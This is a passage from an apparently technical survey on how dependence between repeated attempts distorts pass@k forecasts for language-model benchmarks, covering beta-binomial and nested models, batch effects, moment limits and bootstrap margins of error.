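and treats the number of successes in four attempts as binomial. Buran and Čadek replace the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one and add a single parameter, κ, that controls the extra variation. In the usual form of this model, each pair of agent and task gets its own success rate from a beta distribution centered on the Rasch prediction. The correlation between runs of the same pair, beyond what the Rasch model predicts, is then 1/(κ + 1), so a small κ means strong overdispersion.

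If agent X is better than agent Y overall, a Rasch model predicts that X is better on every task. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, uses a more flexible version in which ability matters more on some tasks than on others. Even in this version, no task can be easier for a weaker agent than for a stronger one. If a weak agent is good at geometry, its extra successes on geometry problems will look like overdispersion.

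Suppose a Rasch model predicts a success rate of 0.5 for one agent on every task. In one case, the agent's true rate is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, and its runs are independent. In another, all the tasks are alike, but a hidden condition sets the rate for each batch of runs to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. With one batch per task, the success counts have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the estimate of κ. But if the agent makes ten more attempts at each task, each in a separate batch, the average pass@10 is 0.826 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

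A second batch of attempts at each task would show whether the extra variation comes from the agent's particular strengths or from conditions that the runs in a batch share. The agent's strengths are the source if it does unexpectedly well on the same tasks again, and shared conditions are the source if its good and bad results move to different tasks. A model with separate terms for agent–task pairs and for batches could estimate both sources, but a single κ fitted to one batch per pair cannot separate them.

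Buran and Čadek also found that the extra parameter hardly changed the ranking of agents (correlation of at least 0.995), but that standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Both findings are compatible with either explanation.

For AIME 2025, models' strengths on particular problems seem the more likely cause of overdispersion. The problems resemble those in the five-session measurement, where ρ between attempts in a session was close to zero. However, Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions, which limits how large such strengths can be. A Rasch model can also produce overdispersion because its curve has the wrong shape, even if runs are independent. Shared failures are more plausible on Toolathlon, where agents rely on external software.

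The finding has not yet changed how evaluators model repeated runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites Buran and Čadek's work, but its proposed method for evaluations with few attempts still assumes that trials are conditionally independent.

### Comparing complete successes with the average rate

The check for dependence from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, described earlier, compares how often all k attempts succeed with the average success rate raised to the power k. Unequal difficulty also produces a gap between the two, which can be very large on a real benchmark. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 had an average success rate of 59.6%, which gives 7.5% when raised to the fifth power, but it passed all five runs on 47.5% of the problems. Unequal difficulty can explain the whole gap. A beta distribution of success rates across problems, with the mean and variance that Zhou and colleagues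 estimated for GPT-4.1, predicts that independent runs would all succeed on about 48% of problems.

That match doesn't prove independence either. A condition that affected all five runs of a problem would increase the estimated variance between problems, and the fitted distribution would include that increase. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* itself lists task difficulty among the conditions that attempts may share, so the check works as its theorem states. But an evaluator can't use it to determine whether fresh attempts at the same problem would be independent.

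With several batches per problem, the evaluator can compare pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from different batches at the same problem, instead of using the average rate. In the example with 20 batches of 50, both attempts succeed in 1.17% of same-batch pairs and 0.98% of different-batch pairs. Dividing the difference by s(1 − s), which is 0.09, gives a ρ of 0.020, as before. A problem's difficulty affects both kinds of pair equally and cancels out, so the evaluator can average the difference over a whole benchmark.

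For pass@k, it is more useful to compare how often all attempts fail than how often all succeed. In the earlier example of two wordings with success rates of 0.02 and 0, 20 attempts from one batch all fail 83.4% of the time, while 20 attempts from 20 separate batches all fail 81.8% of the time. Sharing a wording therefore lowers pass@20 by 1.6 percentage points. Twenty successes in a row would be too rare to observe in either case.

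## How dependence distorts large-k forecasts

Dependence between attempts can make a pass@k forecast too high or too low. The direction depends on whether attempts share conditions in the evaluator's test and whether they will share them in the use being forecast.

### The direction of the error

The problem from earlier sections has two wordings, with a success rate of 0.02 under wording A and 0 under wording B. An evaluator estimates the success rate p from 500 attempts and forecasts pass@1,000 as 1 − (1 − p)^1000. The evaluator may toss a coin once to choose the wording for all 500 attempts, or toss it before each attempt. The user who later makes the 1,000 attempts has the same two options.

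| | User's attempts share one wording (true pass@1,000 averages 0.50) | Each of the user's attempts gets a fresh wording (true pass@1,000 is about 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Test attempts share one wording** | Right on average, but each forecast is about 0 or 1 | Too low on average: each forecast is about 0 or 1, and the average is 0.50 |
| **Each test attempt gets a fresh wording** | Too high: the forecast is about 1.0 | Right: the forecast is about 1.0 |

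If each attempt uses a newly drawn wording, the estimated rate is close to the mean of 0.01 and the forecast is close to 1. But a user who keeps one wording has a 50% chance of drawing wording B and failing all 1,000 attempts.

Half of all tests with one wording produce an estimated rate of about 0.02, and the other half produce exactly 0, which makes the problem look impossible. Every forecast is right if the user keeps the wording that the evaluator tested. But if the user draws a new wording for each attempt, success is almost certain, and the forecasts based on a rate of 0 are badly wrong.

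The same rule holds for any condition that changes the success rate. By Jensen's inequality, pass@k is lower when attempts share a condition than when each attempt draws its own. A test with fresh conditions estimates the higher value, and tests with shared conditions average out to the lower one. A single test with shared conditions can still give a forecast above the higher value. For k = 10, a test with wording A gives a forecast of 0.18, while the true value with fresh wordings is 0.10.

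Both kinds of mismatch are plausible. Kazdan and colleagues want to forecast rare harmful outputs for companies that serve hundreds of millions of users. These users phrase their requests in many ways, so a forecast based on one typical phrasing of each harmful request will, on average, be too low. Forecasts of agents' success may instead be too high, because an evaluator may restore the environment before each attempt and spread the attempts over several days, while a user retries a task 20 times during one outage.

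Many uses fall between the two columns. If the user divides the 1,000 attempts equally among five independently drawn wordings, pass@1,000 is 0.966.

### How small a correlation can matter

Bay and Yearick estimate that ρ is 0.0007 for attempts in the same session, which looks negligible. To illustrate its effect, suppose a problem has a mean success rate of 0.001, and the rate varies between sessions according to a beta distribution with this ρ. The table shows the chance that k attempts in one session all fail.

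| k | kρ | If attempts are independent | If ρ = 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 36.8% | 46.8% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.005% | 5.1% |

Pass@1,000 falls from 0.63 to 0.53. At 10,000 attempts, failure is about a thousand times as likely as the usual formula predicts.

Such a small ρ matters because the success rate is also small. The variance of a session's success rate θ is ρs(1 − s), where s is the mean rate. Here, θ has a standard deviation of 0.00084, or 84% of its mean. Many sessions therefore have success rates far below 0.001, and 1,000 attempts in one of those sessions will probably all fail.

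A rough condition for when ρ matters comes from approximating (1 − θ)^k by a parabola around s. The linear term averages to zero, which leaves

E[(1 − θ)^k] ≈ (1 − s)^k + ½k(k − 1)(1 − s)^(k−2) Var(θ).

Substituting ρs(1 − s) for the variance gives, for small s and large k,

E[(1 − θ)^k] ≈ (1 − s)^k [1 + ½(ks)(kρ)].

Forecasts are most uncertain when ks is near 1, which means about one success is expected in k attempts. In that case, correlation between attempts raises the chance of total failure by a fraction of about kρ/2, which lowers pass@k by about 0.18 × kρ. The usual formula is therefore accurate only if kρ is small. To keep the loss below one percentage point, kρ must be less than about 0.05, so for k = 1,000, ρ must be below 0.00005. The approximation is inaccurate when kρ is not small, and in the last row of the table it greatly understates the error.

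In this condition, k is the number of attempts in the forecast, not in the test. When ρ is 0.0007, a test with batches of 20 attempts has a design effect of only 1.01. Its counts would look binomial even though a forecast for 1,000 attempts is ten percentage points too high.

Measuring ρ precisely enough also takes a very large number of attempts. Bay and Yearick's estimate is based on 640,000 attempts, and its 95% interval still extends 0.0002 either side, which is four times the threshold of 0.00005. On a problem with a success rate of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 attempts yields about one success on average, which is too few to show whether successes cluster.

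### Why a pooled correlation may not apply to hard problems

Bay and Yearick's estimate combines 500 problems on which the model's average success rate was about 0.27. The value for problems the model rarely solves could be much smaller or larger.

The correlation between attempts in the same session, ρ, would be much smaller for hard problems if a session raised or lowered every problem's success rate by a similar proportion. For a problem with a success rate of 0.5, a ρ of 0.0007 corresponds to a standard deviation between sessions of about 2.6% of that rate. The same 2.6% variation on a problem with a success rate of 0.001 gives a ρ of 0.0000007, which would have no noticeable effect on pass@1,000.

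The distortion would be much larger if hard problems were solvable only under unusual conditions. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's problems have a success rate of 0.5 in every session. The rest have a rate of 0.02 in one session out of 20 and zero in the others, for a mean of 0.001. For these hard problems, ρ is 0.019, and pass@1,000 within a session is 0.05 instead of the 0.63 expected if attempts were independent. But the pooled ρ, which divides the average variance between sessions by the average of s(1 − s), is only 0.000008. The easy problems contribute nearly all of the denominator, so the pooled ρ barely reflects the dependence between attempts on the hard ones.

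A low pooled ρ is therefore reassuring about the benchmark's average score but provides little information about pass@k at large k, which depends on the hard problems.

### Misusing the effective sample size

Replacing k with the effective sample size, k divided by the design effect, can make a forecast too low. Suppose the mean success rate is 0.1, ρ is 0.5, and the shared success rates follow a beta distribution. The correct pass@1,000 is then 0.53, while assuming independence gives 1.00. The effective sample size of 1,000 attempts is 2.0, and putting this into the usual formula gives 1 − 0.9^2.0 = 0.19.

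The effective sample size describes how well the attempts estimate the mean rate, and it can't exceed 1/ρ. Pass@k can keep rising beyond the value this limit implies, because an extra attempt can still produce the first success. With a ρ of 0.5, substituting the effective sample size for k gives at most 0.19 for any k, yet pass@10 is already 0.26 in the beta case.

The substitution can also overestimate pass@k. In the two-wording example, with a mean rate of 0.01 and a ρ of 1/99, 1,000 attempts have an effective sample size of 90, which gives a pass@1,000 of 0.60. The correct value is 0.50 with the two wordings and 0.91 with a beta distribution that has the same mean and ρ, so no formula that uses only k, the mean and ρ can be right in both cases.

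Bay and Yearick recommend that evaluators report the effective sample size next to the number of attempts, to show "how much of a sampling budget is real". They also state that the design effect is exact only for the success fraction, and they treat pass@k separately. A reader who sees only the effective sample size could easily miss that restriction.

### What the mean and ρ leave open

The mean success rate and ρ determine pass@1 and pass@2 exactly. For larger k, they only limit pass@k to a range, which can be very wide. The table shows this for a mean of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.111.

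| k | Lowest possible pass@k (rates of 0 or 0.2) | Beta distribution | Highest possible pass@k (rates of 0.089 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.611 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

In the lowest case, half of all conditions make success impossible and the other half give a success rate of 0.2. In the highest case, about 1% of conditions guarantee success and the rest give a success rate of 0.089. Pass@3 differs by less than a percentage point across the three distributions.

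*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern for majority votes on questions with two possible answers. Two attempts per question are enough to determine the mean success rate and ρ, which limit the accuracy of a three-attempt vote to a range at most 12.5 percentage points wide. The range can be much wider for votes with more attempts. If the mean is 0.5 and ρ is 0.01, it is half a point wide for three attempts and 99 points wide for an unlimited number. This is because all the success rates could be close to 0.5, and an unlimited vote is always right when the rate is just above 0.5 and always wrong when it is just below.

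### What n attempts per problem can determine

Singh and Singh's theorem extends this reasoning from two attempts per problem to any number. It shows that n attempts per problem determine the first n moments of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across problems.

The proof starts from the chance of seeing c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen problem,

C(n, c) E[p^c (1 − p)^(n−c)].

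Expanding the binomial probability of each count gives powers of p up to p^n. The n + 1 possible counts have probabilities that add up to one, so the data supply n independent numbers, which are equivalent to the first n moments of p. Adding problems makes the estimates of these moments more precise, but it doesn't provide the higher moments needed to calculate pass@k when k is greater than n.

If each problem gets three attempts and success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes each occur on a quarter of the problems. The same happens if half the problems have a success rate of 0.211 and the other half 0.789. Pass@10 is 0.909 in the even case and 0.953 in the two-rate case. After 100 attempts, about 1% of problems remain unsolved in the even case, compared with fewer than one in ten billion in the other. Singh and Singh give a similar pair for 64 attempts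 per problem, in which the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially in one case and only as 1/(k + 1) in the other. They also construct two smooth distributions that produce identical counts but have different power-law exponents, so the counts don't determine the exponent b from the section on difficulty either.

If two attempts at the same problem always had the same outcome, each problem's success rate would be 0 or 1, and pass@k would equal pass@1 for every k.

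The first section gave the range of pass@1,000 values that Singh and Singh calculated for Llama-3-8B on MATH, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. The table adds three cases and gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which is one minus pass@1,000. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Benchmark and model | Share in the records | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
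|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the upper end of the range for Llama-3-70B on MATH is about 2,600 times the lower end. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow. GSM8K has the narrowest because one problem, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, accounts for all the remaining failures. The model solves every other problem more than 20% of the time, so a problem with zero or one success in 64 attempts is almost always one like that. On MATH, several problems have different low success rates and are harder to tell apart.

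No simple rule predicts how wide the range will be. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh kept the hard problems fixed and changed only the success rates of the easy ones. The relative width of the range changed by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts per problem, and by a factor of more than 10^16 with 64.

Real benchmarks also have a limited number of problems, which adds sampling error. Singh and Singh provide a crude interval that allows for this error without assuming a particular distribution of success rates. The share of problems unsolved after k attempts can't be higher than the share unsolved after a smaller number n, and by Jensen's inequality it can't be lower than that share raised to the power k/n. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, with 128 problems and 16 attempts at each, the typical 95% interval for pass@1,000 runs from 0.58 to almost exactly 1.

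A beta-binomial forecast assumes a shape for the missing part of the distribution, so it gives a single value, which sometimes falls outside the possible range. Singh and Singh fitted a beta-binomial to the counts expected from 64 attempts per problem and compared it with estimates that allow a small success rate even for problems with no recorded successes.

| Benchmark and model | Estimated unsolved share after 1,000 attempts | Beta-binomial forecast |
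|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

The forecast is somewhat pessimistic in three cases and far too optimistic on GSM8K, where a smooth curve fitted to many easy problems gives almost no probability to a single very hard one. Dependence doesn't cause these errors, because the calculation treats the attempts as independent. A missed beta-binomial forecast is therefore not enough to show that attempts are dependent.

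Dependent attempts can also make the calculated ranges too narrow. Liu tested this on 128 problems by having a cache return each answer three times. The first two answers to a problem then always agreed, so the range of possible vote accuracies shrank to a single value, which missed the observed accuracy by up to 0.78 percentage points.

### When batch effects look like difficulty

Most evaluations run one batch of attempts at each problem, so they can't separate the problem's difficulty from the effect of a condition that the whole batch shares.

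Suppose the counts fit a beta-binomial model perfectly, with a mean of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.111. One explanation is that problems differ in difficulty and conditions don't matter. Another is that every problem has the same average success rate, 0.1, but each batch's rate depends on its conditions. The data and the forecast are the same in both cases.

| k | Beta-binomial forecast | Truth under fresh conditions, if problems differ | Truth under fresh conditions, if batches differ |
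|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

If the variation comes from batches, a user who draws new conditions for every attempt will average over good and bad conditions and succeed more often than forecast. The forecast is too low because the model fits a batch run under bad conditions as a hard problem, with the same low success rate on future attempts.

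When difficulty and batch conditions both vary, the forecast is still too low under fresh conditions, because Jensen's inequality applies to each problem separately. The forecast would be right for a user who runs one new batch on each problem, with conditions drawn as in the test.

More flexible models can make the mistake look more convincing. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues report in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* that explicitly modeling a share of problems with a zero success rate was particularly informative when many rates were near zero. But suppose every problem on a benchmark has the two wordings from the earlier example, and the evaluator draws one wording per problem. A model with a zero-rate share would fit the counts perfectly by treating half the problems as impossible. It would forecast a pass@1,000 of 0.50, although a user who tried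 fresh wordings would solve nearly all of them.

Testing the forecast on additional attempts from the same batch won't reveal the error. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* fits mixtures of up to four beta distributions to a few attempts per problem and compares the forecasts with results from 80 recorded attempts. The mixtures gave more accurate forecasts than the plug-in method beyond the observed number of attempts. But the few attempts were a subset of the 80, so any condition common to all 80 affected the forecast and the reference equally.

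Adaptive sampling can make this distortion worse. Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving more attempts to the problems that look hardest, because these matter most at large k. If a problem looks hard because its batch got wording B, and the extra attempts use the same wording, the evaluator will use much of the sampling budget to confirm a failure that another wording would have avoided. Drawing new conditions for each round of extra attempts would prevent this.

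Similar confusion arises elsewhere when a study's design leaves out a source of variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that studies with one output per prompt can mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of the prompt. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompt changes, the reported contribution of prompts is only an upper bound because it can include variation between runs.

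### Matching the test to the forecast

The most direct fix is to vary the wording in the test the same way it will vary in use. If users will draw a new wording for each attempt, the evaluator should do the same. If users will keep one wording for all their attempts, the evaluator should run many batches, each with its own randomly drawn wording, make a forecast from each batch, and average the forecasts.

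For users who keep one wording, precision depends mainly on the number of batches. In the two-wording example, 20 batches of 200 attempts estimate the average pass@1,000 with a standard error of about 0.11. A single batch with the same total of 4,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.5, because its forecast is either 0 or 1.

This repair requires knowing how people will use the model, which evaluators often don't know. They can vary prompts and restore environments, but they can't sample future server settings or model updates.

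A developer could leave the test as it is and have the deployed software draw a new prompt for every attempt. Liu did this with eight wordings on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Drawing the wording independently keeps the attempts independent, but it doesn't guarantee a good success rate. A majority vote of three attempts with varied wordings was correct 81.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a single attempt with the most direct wording.

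### Using several batches per problem

An evaluator can separate difficulty from batch effects by running at least two batches per problem under independently drawn conditions. Across many problems, the covariance between the success rates of the two batches estimates how much the problems differ. In the example with a ρ of 0.111, this covariance would be 0.01 if all the variation came from problems and zero if it all came from batches.

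With several batches, an evaluator can also estimate pass@k under fresh conditions without fitting a statistical model, for k up to the number of batches. The evaluator multiplies the failure rates of k different batches, averages this product over all possible choices of k batches, and subtracts the average from one. The estimate is unbiased because, for a fixed problem, batches run under independent conditions are independent of each other.

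Suppose three batches of ten attempts at one problem produce 0, 0 and 4 successes.

| Estimate of pass@3 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts under one shared condition | Apply the Chen estimator to each batch, then average | 0.278 |
| All 30 attempts pooled | Apply the Chen estimator once | 0.360 |
| Three attempts, each under a fresh condition | 1 − (1 × 1 × 0.6) | 0.400 |

Pooling gives a value between the other two because some sets of three attempts come from a single batch and others span more than one. An evaluator who merges several sessions into one record and applies the usual estimator therefore gets an estimate that matches neither kind of use.

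Twenty batches allow a direct estimate of pass@20 under fresh conditions, but not of pass@1,000. For larger k, the evaluator still needs a model.

### Nested models

A nested model gives each problem its own success rate and lets each batch vary around it. A common version works with log-odds, which keeps all success rates between 0 and 1:

log[θ / (1 − θ)] = a + u + v.

Here θ is the success rate in one batch, a is the overall level, u is the effect of the problem and v is the effect of the batch. The forecaster usually assumes that u and v follow normal distributions and estimates their variances from the data.

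The same fitted model gives both kinds of forecast. For fresh conditions, the forecaster averages θ over v to get the problem's mean success rate p, then calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a shared condition, the forecaster calculates 1 − (1 − θ)^k for each possible v, then averages the results. Setting v to zero, as if every batch were typical, makes both forecasts wrong. If v has a standard deviation of 1 and successes are rare, the mean rate is about 1.65 times the rate at v = 0, because good batches raise the rate more than bad batches lower it.

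In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on related statistical models, which NIST's *New Report* summarizes. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the agency separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It found that the statistical models often give narrower margins of error than simple averages but require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. To forecast pass@k under changing conditions, an evaluator would also need to add a batch term to the model and collect several batches per question.

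Milletarì and Kundu offer a similar framework for evaluating agents, grouping attempts by task and tasks by scenario, such as retail or banking. Their model assumes that attempts at a task are independent, and they leave dependent attempts to future work. Batches would fit naturally as a level between tasks and attempts.

The limits in Singh and Singh's theorem still apply to a nested model. With two batches per problem, a forecaster can estimate how much batch effects vary, but a large-k forecast for a shared condition depends on how often conditions make success nearly impossible. A normal distribution for v never makes success impossible, so it would fit the two-wording example badly. The forecaster can try several distributions and report how much the forecast changes.

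### Margins of error

A common way to calculate a margin of error is the bootstrap. The forecaster draws many new data sets at random, with replacement, from the original one, repeats the forecast on each, and measures how much the results vary. Drawing attempts individually treats them all as independent, which usually makes the margin too narrow. The forecaster should instead draw whole groups of related results, using the largest such groups in the data.

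For a forecast about new problems, with separate batches for each problem, the independent unit is the problem. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average score was 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping by task and 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. If several problems share an app or a source text, the independent unit is the whole group of related problems.

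The bootstrap is more complicated when each session covers the entire benchmark, because all the problems share the session's conditions and neither problems nor sessions are nested within the other. The forecaster can draw problems and sessions separately and then combine the draws. With three sessions, the result will be unreliable, and with one, the bootstrap can't measure variation between sessions. Zhou and colleagues drew problems first and then runs within each problem, which is suitable if the runs are independent but can't show how results would vary between jobs.

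The bootstrap measures random error but doesn't correct a forecast made for the wrong conditions. In the two-wording example, a large test with fresh wordings would give a narrow interval close to 1, while the true average for users who keep one wording is 0.50.

Some evaluation choices shouldn't go into the margin of error. Messing distinguishes prompt variants and repeated runs, whose random effects shrink as evaluators average over more of them, from fixed choices such as the temperature, the model and the scoring method. More attempts at one temperature don't reduce the uncertainty about results at another, so Messing recommends showing separately how the result changes with these fixed choices.

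### Stating the conditions

Singh and Singh recommend that anyone who publishes a forecast beyond the observed number of attempts state exactly what it predicts and how the test was designed. They also recommend reporting the range of values the data allow without a model, or a confidence region, and presenting any model's forecast as conditional on its assumptions. To account for dependence between attempts, the forecaster should also state which conditions the test attempts shared and which the future attempts will share.

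A forecaster who doesn't know whether future attempts will share a condition can give two values of pass@k, one for attempts that all share a condition and one for attempts that each draw their own. If the user draws several conditions independently and makes some attempts under each, pass@k falls between these values. For the two-wording problem, the forecast pass@1,000 would be about 0.50 if the user keeps one randomly chosen wording and about 1.0 if the user draws a new one for each attempt.
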